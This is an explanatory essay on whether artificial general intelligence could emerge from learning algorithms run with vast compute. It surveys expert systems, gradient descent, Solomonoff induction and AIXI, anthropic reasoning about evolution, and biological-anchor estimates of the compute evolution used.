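# Could artificial general intelligence come from a learning algorithm run with vast compute?

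## What does it mean to grow an AI instead of programming it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have long disagreed about how to build it. Some expected to write down its knowledge and ways of reasoning piece by piece, as programmers write other software. Others expected to write only a learning algorithm, a procedure that changes a system step by step so that it scores better on some measure, and to get the abilities by running it with a lot of computation. Today's leading AI systems come from learning algorithms. The scaling hypothesis is the view that AGI could come from them too, because simple networks and learning algorithms become generally intelligent when given enough computation and varied data.

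Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis, but does not place the leaves. Similarly, Amodei writes, developers choose a network's general layout, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network's internal mechanisms emerge from these without anyone designing them.

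### Rules that people write

The older approach is easiest to see in an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections. *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by William van Melle, gives one of its rules. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and lives without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it is *Bacteroides*. Usually a medical expert stated such a rule in English and a programmer turned it into code. MYCIN grew to about 500 rules.

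To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieved every rule whose conclusion concerned its identity and checked the rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, the program looked for other rules that would settle it. If that failed, it printed a question for the doctor, who could type WHY to see the rule being applied. People had written all of the program's information about bacteria.

Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, attempted the same for common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of inferring whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc needs written statements that a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, the accomplishments of loved ones make people happy, and happy people smile. The program assumes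 that the person is *not* smiling and combines the statements until it reaches a contradiction. The answer is only probable, since some parents do not love their children, but a reader can inspect every step behind it.

That transparency required people to write tens of millions of statements by hand, which Lenat and Marcus estimate took 2,000 person-years over four decades. The *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) calls Cyc impressive but finds that it never became a generally useful common-sense service, partly because questions in ordinary language never quite match its exact symbols. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) notes significant progress on several of the tasks intended for Cyc, including machine translation and speech understanding. Most of that progress came from systems that learn from data.

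### Weights that training sets

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. People write the code that does the arithmetic and the code that adjusts the weights, and both can be short. Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), fits the full procedure for training and running a small language model into 200 lines of Python. Those lines cover the set of documents, the code that cuts text into pieces, the layout of the network, and the machinery for adjusting it. Karpathy's *nanochat*, which produces a model that can hold a conversation, takes around 8,000 lines, and Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that training it can cost as little as $100. Neither program contains a rule about daughters or bacteria. What the finished model can do with such subjects depends on its weights, which no human writes because there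 are too many, as Karpathy's earlier essay *Software 2.0* points out.

The usual way of setting them is gradient descent, and a model with a single weight is enough to show how it works. Suppose the model predicts the price of a taxi ride by multiplying the distance by a weight *w*, and that the only example in the data is a ride of 2 kilometers that cost $6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 1, so the model predicts $2. The *loss* is a number measuring how wrong the predictions are. Here it can be the square of the error:

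loss = (2*w* − 6)² = (2 − 6)² = 16

Calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast it changes as *w* rises:

slope = 2 × 2 × (2*w* − 6) = −16

The negative sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss. The algorithm therefore moves *w* against the slope, by a small fraction of it that the programmer has chosen, in this case 0.05:

new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The model now predicts $3.60 and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28, and after ten steps it is about 2.99. The programmer supplied the data, the form of the model, the loss and the step size, but did not write the correct price of $3 per kilometer into the code. Repeating the step moved *w* toward that price.

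Large networks go through the same cycle with billions of weights, each with its own slope. The first stage of training for a language model is *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 1.39, and it would fall to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Reducing this loss over enormous amounts of text favors weights that encode anything useful for prediction, including facts and grammar.

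Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a model could learn from this one task. After pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, they put instructions and sometimes a few worked examples in its input. It could translate, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, though it struggled on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Its weights did not change during these tests. Brown and colleagues call this *in-context learning*, and the ability to pick up a task from the input comes from training. They leave open how far GPT-3 was learning new tasks and how far it was recognizing patterns from its training.

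Evolutionary search makes copies of a system with random changes, scores them, keeps the best and repeats, all without calculating slopes. In the taxi example it might try weights of 0.6, 1.3 and 1.9, find losses of about 23, 11.6 and 4.8, and continue from 1.9. With one weight, this works as well as gradient descent, or better with a lucky draw. With billions of weights it is far less efficient, because a random change moves many of them the wrong way and nobody can tell from a single score which ones. The method is attractive because it works wherever someone can compare results, even if the thing being varied is a body plan or a computer program for which nobody can calculate a slope.

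Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. The taxi model was trained with the right answers, whereas a system learning chess by RL may get only a win or a loss at the end of each game. The algorithm makes choices that came before a reward more likely and those that came before a failure less likely. Over many games, the good moves stand out from moves that merely happened to be in a winning game. RL often uses gradient descent to change the weights. It is distinctive because the system's own actions generate the training data. The system can therefore find strategies that no human example contains, but it learns little while it is failing at everything. Developers of language models commonly pretrain first and apply RL afterward.

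### Counting the computation

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. A rough rule for training a language model is six FLOP per weight for each piece of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the slopes. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion pieces of text, so the total is

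6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

If all eight billion people alive did one such operation every second without rest, they would need more than a million years to finish.

Because the quantities vary so widely, researchers compare them by *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about three orders of magnitude less than the largest. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times the GPT-3 figure according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), or just under one order of magnitude more. Later training runs are much larger. On this scale an error of a factor of two hardly matters, but an error of six orders of magnitude can be the difference between a project that a company could pay for and one that nobody could. The fitted formulas that relate compute to performance are called scaling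 laws.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of growing a mind is about as old as the electronic computer. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to pass for a person in written conversation, and first considered writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that this would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace might finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and he thought a faster method was desirable.

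The alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. Nobody would get the program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. The experimenter ought to be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness doesn't have to wait for a random change to fix it.

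Turing's account of teaching by punishment and reward comes close to a definition of RL, and it includes a limitation that still applies: a pupil taught only this way can take in no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in a language as well. He described both a very simple starting machine and one with a complete system of logic built in, and did not choose between them. Much later, Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit computation tend to beat built-in human knowledge. Turing also expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

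All this was a proposal, and Turing admitted he had no very convincing arguments for it. He had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. His 1950 proposal relied on learning, as the modern argument does, but not on vast compute. He thought computers probably didn't need to become any faster, and he allowed for less than a hundredth of the storage that GPT-3's weights alone take up.

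### What would count as AGI

"Nearly all intellectual work" is open to interpretation, and authors have made it more precise in different ways. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. As a guide to what "general" means, the report uses a more abstract measure, the Legg–Hutter score, but does not try to calculate it. The score averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight.

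In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to have at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this by adapting tests that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, count for 10% each, and AGI requires a score of 100%. A system that cannot store new memories could therefore score at most 90%, however strong its other abilities are.

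Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes AGI as an artificial scientist that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He considers a system more adaptable if it needs fewer examples and less energy to learn.

The choice of definition can change whether the same system counts as AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 because it could solve unfamiliar problems in fields from mathematics to law. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says such systems fail this test because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities.

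The choice of definition also matters for an argument about compute. A system that reached human skill only after reading thousands of times more than any person could might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition but not Bennett's, which penalizes needing so much data. Some forecasters avoid the choice by asking about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Whether an AI is transformative depends on its consequences, which a high score on a battery of mental tests does not establish. Hendrycks and colleagues say their own score does not directly predict automation.

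### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that enough compute would produce AGI may mean several things. The *in-principle claim* is that some finite amount of compute, however large, would be enough. The *reachable-compute claim* is that an amount people can build within decades would be enough. The *present-methods claim* is that today's training methods would produce AGI with more compute and data, without any fundamentally new idea.

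Suppose, for illustration, that AGI required at least 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The in-principle claim would be true, but the reachable-compute claim would almost certainly be false, because the training run would have to be more than 26 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's. Bennett's position is similar. He grants that scale will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence", and he expects AGI to come from a fusion of several methods.

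One could just as consistently think that computers are large enough, or soon will be, but that the right learning algorithm is missing. Turing was close to this view in 1950, when he expected engineering to keep up and called the problem mainly one of programming. Lenat and Marcus also look beyond present methods, because they hold that a general AI worthy of trust must combine language models with formal reasoning of the kind in Cyc. That leaves open whether a less trustworthy system could match people without such reasoning. Genewein and colleagues think present methods might continue to bring progress or might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

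The reachable-compute claim and the present-methods claim each imply the in-principle claim. But the present-methods claim does not imply that the compute is reachable, because it sets no limit on how much is needed. Today's methods might work but require 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Anyone who predicts a date for AGI by extending the record of current systems therefore needs both the present-methods claim and the reachable-compute claim.

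## Is any amount of computation known to be enough?

The in-principle claim puts no limit on compute, so mathematicians can study it without considering what anyone could build. They describe a learner with unlimited or enormous resources and prove how well it would do. Their proofs assume that a program with the right abilities exists and that there is a way to tell good performance from bad. The best evidence that such a program is possible is the human brain, which evolution produced without a designer. Evolution is much weaker evidence of how much computation it would take to produce those abilities again.

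### Learning by trying every program

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal way to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. Consider every computer program whose output begins with the sequence so far. Many programs fit, and they disagree about the next digit. *Solomonoff induction* gives each of them a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. It then takes a weighted vote:

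probability that the next digit is 1 = weight of fitting programs that print 1 next ÷ weight of fitting programs that print 0 or 1 next

Suppose a program 100 bits long generates the sequence. That program always fits, so the total weight of the fitting programs, which starts at no more than 1, never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the vote favors the wrong digit, the true digit eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The weight can halve at most 100 times before it reaches 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the method makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is and whatever it is about.

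No computer can run the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A real machine can only approximate the vote, with no way to tell how close the approximation is.

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that a computer can run for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. *Levin search* runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length *l* bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the machine's time. If a program of that length would solve the problem in *t* steps, the search finds an answer within roughly 2ˡ × *t* steps.

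Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards and treats every program that fits its experience as a possible description of the world. It rates each way of acting as follows:

value = sum, over all fitting programs, of 2^(−length) × the total reward that the program predicts

AIXI then takes the action with the highest value. It would get the highest Legg–Hutter score, the abstract measure of generality in Genewein and colleagues' report. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is impossible to compute.

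Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in finite time. It uses only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only the programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward, using proofs up to a chosen length, and takes the action from the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by his measure, as every program that meets these conditions. Each decision takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps, after a one-time search for proofs that also takes exponential time.

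The factor 2ˡ makes this useless in practice. Take candidates of up to 100 bits, which is about the size of twelve characters of text, and allow each a million steps:

2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps

A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe, to make one decision. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time, and even Karpathy's 200-line training program is tens of thousands of bits long.

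### What the theorems leave open

Hutter's and Levin's results show that if a program of limited length and speed can do what people do, a finite search with a suitable test can match it. They do not show that such a program exists. People who believe it does usually argue that the brain is a physical object and that a computer can simulate physical processes as precisely as needed, so some program would behave as a brain does. This view of physics and the mind is widely held, but it is not a theorem about learning.

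Besides compute, Levin search needs a procedure that recognizes a correct answer, and AIXI needs a reward from outside. Nobody can write a test for general intelligence that is as reliable as checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. A search for the shortest program that passes a fixed exam might find one that exploits a flaw in the exam. The Legg–Hutter score avoids this by covering every computable task, but that also makes it impossible to calculate.

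The weights also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the language can add only a fixed number of mistakes, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unlucky choice of language, AIXI can start out nearly certain that it will lose all future reward if it departs from one particular routine. It then never departs from the routine, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

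Two other theorems often come up in this debate. In 1989 George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a neural network with a single layer of intermediate units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if it has enough units. These *universal approximation* theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent will find them, that a realistic amount of data will single them out, or that the number of units will be manageable. A table of answers can also represent any function of 100 yes-or-no inputs, but it needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows to do so.

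Skeptics cite the *no-free-lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. Averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, no learning algorithm does better than any other. For example, there are 16 ways to label four objects "yes" or "no". After a learner has seen the labels for three of them, only two of these ways remain possible, one with "yes" for the last object and one with "no". If both count equally, every method of guessing is right half the time.

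The no-free-lunch theorem would rule out a general learner only if the world were equally likely to follow any rule, including the vast majority of rules that have no pattern. The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, which gives simple rules more weight. A learner does need some built-in preference of this kind, but the same preference may work for languages, physics and chess. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks have a good one.

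### The argument from evolution

Evolution can serve as an example in place of the missing premise. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers used it. Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. Chalmers reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, so people can probably produce it too before long.

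Everything depends on why people should be able to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom separate two answers, which share their opening premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.

The next premises of the *argument from problem difficulty* are that a problem that was not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers, and that engineers will probably soon solve any problem that isn't extremely hard. The argument does not assume that they will use any particular method. Its weak point is the step from evolution to engineers, which needs some independent reason for optimism about AI researchers. Shulman and Bostrom add that enough optimism would make the argument superfluous, because researchers that clever could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

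The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* relies on compute instead. Its additional premise is that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat as much selection as our ancestors went through, and to do so within a human timescale. Running evolutionary search on them would then yield human-level intelligence. This is a version of the reachable-compute claim. Without the words "before long", it supports the in-principle claim, and even critics of particular estimates accept that version. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) disputes one well-known estimate of how much compute evolution used, but accepts that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans.

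### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Intelligence evolved on Earth, but that does not rule out that it was extremely hard to evolve, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it happened. *Observer selection effects* lists coincidences that may have been necessary for intelligence to evolve, such as an unusually stable star and a giant planet that deflects comets, and points out that every intelligent species would find such coincidences in its past.

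Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve step by step to the human level, and they do so on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In either case, every civilization would observe that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. If intelligence is hard in this sense, a simulated rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it.

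Whether our existence helps distinguish these possibilities depends on how to reason from the fact that one is an observer, which is unsettled. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

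Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some relevant group. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% are. Learning that your room is one of the first ten therefore favors heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which favors tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your room number. Learning that it is one of the first ten then favors heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

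SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. With SSA, and with evolved intelligent beings as the group, all observers find that they evolved no matter how hard it was, so we learn nothing about the difficulty from the fact that we evolved. With SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely relative to Hard Intelligence, because it predicts 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people in our situation. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone using SIA should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent betting on Non-hard Intelligence, even if all other evidence favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one.

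SIA thus supports the premise, but it also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A reader who finds that unacceptable has to look at the details of the fossil and biological record instead.

The dispute matters less to the claim that some amount of computation would be enough in principle, because even a search over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ simulated planets, though absurdly large, is finite. But the selection effect makes it harder to infer, from intelligence having evolved on one planet, that a feasible amount of compute would be enough.

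### Clever crows and leftover time

Under SSA, we can still learn from things that evolution did more often than our existence required. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The human lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago, and both crows and elephants have impressive abilities. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have existed without these other lineages becoming clever, so their success is evidence against the idea that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly complex brains took extraordinary luck.

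The evidence does not rule out luck earlier or later in evolution. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, along with genes that may have mattered in ways nobody has noticed, so the luck could have come before their lineages split. It could also have come later, since no other surviving species reached the human level. A crow's brain may work in a way that does not extend to human thought, much as a program that beats people at chess cannot easily be adapted to other subjects. Or the last stage may be easy, but the first species to complete it prevents others from following, as humans did by driving competitors extinct and occupying the niche.

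The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will remain habitable for perhaps another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to match the lifespan of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared early, and we did not. Carter concluded that it is much longer and that planets like ours usually become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, which counts against the evolutionary argument.

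The timing of people's appearance on Earth also limits how many improbable steps can have come before it. A step is *hard* if it would typically take longer than a planet's habitable period. When *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. People appeared after roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. Among planets that complete all the steps, the share that do so at least this early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps that is 21%, the figure economist Robin Hanson obtained. For a hundred steps it is about one in five billion, so a history with hundreds of hard steps would almost always have finished much closer to the end of the habitable period.

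This limits the number of steps but not the difficulty of any one of them. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks, and whose attempt we hear about only if it succeeds. In the successful cases, a lock that would normally take a million years opens about as quickly as one that would normally take an hour. A single hard step could therefore have required almost any amount of luck, and we couldn't tell from how long it took.

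Such a step matters for AI if it involved luck in the design of brains, but not if it involved luck in the origin of cells, which computers do not need. Shulman and Bostrom infer that the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged very probably contain at most one hard step, but that could be the step that matters most for AI. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how it could have happened. In its account, an easily evolved part of the brain develops alongside a crude version of a second part, until luck produces a far better version of the second.

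Overall, Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA strongly supports the premise, while the evidence under SSA is mixed and perhaps gives moderate support. That seems fair for the evolution of early nervous systems into brains like those of crows and octopuses. But we have only one example of evolution going from that level of intelligence to the human level.

### Counting the computation in animal brains

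If the premise is true and one Earth is enough, we then need to estimate how much computation evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom reason that most of the computation in a simulation would go to testing each animal, which means running its brain, so they count neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, the total is 10²⁴. The figure of 100,000 is deliberately generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying the total by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons.

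The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior realistically, takes 1.2 million, and still more detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude. Models that describe whole groups of neurons at once could save two or three orders compared with the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. With the simple model, the required speed is

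10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, since 10²⁵ × (1.2 × 10⁶ × 10⁴) × 10⁹ is about 10⁴⁴. The lower end doesn't follow, because taking three orders of magnitude off the simple model leaves 1 FLOP/s per neuron and a speed of 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed figure.

The correction fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion better. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would add about 15 orders of magnitude, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom write that a century would not be enough, which is clearly true for 10³⁴ FLOP/s but only barely true for 10³¹.

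A machine would have to sustain these speeds for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range corresponds to a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a total directly. ("TAI" is transformative AI.) Cotra's *evolution anchor*, one of six estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, starts with nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive at any time. Cotra assumes that each worm's nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, that this population is typical of our ancestors, and that neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

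10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Humans would add little. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, today's seven billion or so perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none.

Cotra's total is close to the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is weak confirmation because two differences between the estimates cancel out. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 30 times fewer neurons in all than Shulman and Bostrom's animals, but Cotra allows each neuron about 30 times more computation than their least demanding model does. With the simple 1,000-FLOP neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's total would be 3 × 10⁴⁴.

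Cotra's text gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴¹ FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes is 17 orders of magnitude more than Google used to train PaLM. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, instead gives Cotra's anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

### The cost of a world to live in

Sempere objects that brains do not evolve in isolation. How a neuron fires depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation must compute that too, just as a program learning the board game Go needs a board as well as a network. Neither Cotra's figure nor Shulman and Bostrom's includes this computation. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and gives examples ranging from the video game Minecraft to a full planet with an atmosphere.

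Ahuja and Schmidt quantify this and other criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but neither could simulate a world for 10²¹ worms. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is only about one operation per worm every 60 years. Simulating the environment would take comparatively little computation only if the population were much smaller or most of the world were left out.

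The other extreme is to simulate the molecules themselves. Ahuja and Schmidt report an estimate by the blogger Meandering Moose, who assumes one FLOP per atom per second and multiplies the atoms in ten billion people by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings. The result is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The factor of a million is arbitrary, and Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP per atom is far too low. The estimate mostly illustrates how fast the compute required rises when a simulation has to copy nature exactly.

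Another approach starts from energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. The researcher Ege Erdil divided the energy that Earth receives in a year by this minimum, at roughly the temperature of outer space, and got about 10⁴⁷ erasures. He then reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because a FLOP needs many erasures, Earth is warmer than space, living things use far more energy per erasure than the limit, and most of the energy does not go into evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP per year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with human efficiency and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the body's.

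They present these last figures as upper bounds, but the figures bound only the information processing that took place in nature. A digital computer may need far more energy to simulate a falling leaf than the leaf needs to fall. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that the calculation probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

Erdil also estimated how much the selection effect should add to Cotra's figure, in case Earth was lucky. Using Hanson's model of how often civilizations arise, he put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise it to at most 10⁴⁷. He thinks no correction is necessary if all the important abilities evolved within the last ten million years. Both conclusions depend heavily on Hanson's model.

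Before anyone can search for a brain-like design, someone has to specify the range of designs to search. Lin argues in *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that nobody knows how to specify a range that contains a general intelligence and is practical to search. Evolution varied DNA, and chemistry turned the DNA into growing bodies and brains. A programmer would have to write a substitute for that chemistry. Simulating the chemistry itself would avoid the problem, but the compute required would be closer to the molecular estimate than to Cotra's. So 10⁴¹ FLOP, a rough count of the computation animal brains did, is not known to be enough, because a machine with that much compute would still need a world and a suitable set of designs to try.

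### How much could engineers save?

All these totals are for evolution as it happened, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list many kinds of waste. Much of animal evolution went into immune defenses against parasites, which were evolving too. Where most individuals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful, and a larger brain always uses more energy. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, arrange tests in order of difficulty, and use electricity instead of having to evolve a metabolism.

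Researchers could also shorten the tests, since finding out whether a simulated animal is clever may take far fewer operations than running its brain for a whole natural life. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best training ground would resemble nature, and think an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient. Cotra expects the environment to take much less computation to run than the agent in it. If they are right, Sempere's objection is much weaker, although nobody has shown that general intelligence can evolve in such a simple world.

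Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on food and space. Survival is also a noisy signal of intelligence, because a clever animal can die in a flood. Existing AI seems to do better than evolution per unit of compute. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra estimates that our ancestors' nervous systems performed more than that every second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were tiny and resembled jellyfish.

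The comparison is suggestive, but it favors AlphaStar, which plays a single game and learned partly from records of human matches. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, and its ancestors had no one to copy. The comparison is still part of why Cotra thinks the evolution anchor is probably too high. Cotra puts the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more compute than this anchor at about 10%, considers 25% defensible, and does not see how anyone could defend 50%.

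That is a judgment, and no one has found a way to calculate the savings. To work out how much smaller the population or how much simpler the world could be, we would need to know how rare good designs are and how smoothly small improvements lead to them, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to establish. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Taking 25 orders off the bottom of their corrected range leaves 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-millionth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, while taking 5 orders off the top leaves 3 × 10⁴⁶, more than any foreseeable computer could supply.

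## How much must people still design?

Engineers can design parts of a system themselves and leave a learning algorithm to find the rest, which may take far less compute than repeating evolution. But more compute will not supply the parts that people have to invent. If every major advance in AI has depended on a new human idea, the present-methods claim is doubtful even if computers are already large enough.

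### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for designing very little is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL. Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes these programs. He thinks researchers repeat this mistake because they plan as if their computers will stay the same, although computation becomes vastly cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. He names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely with more compute.

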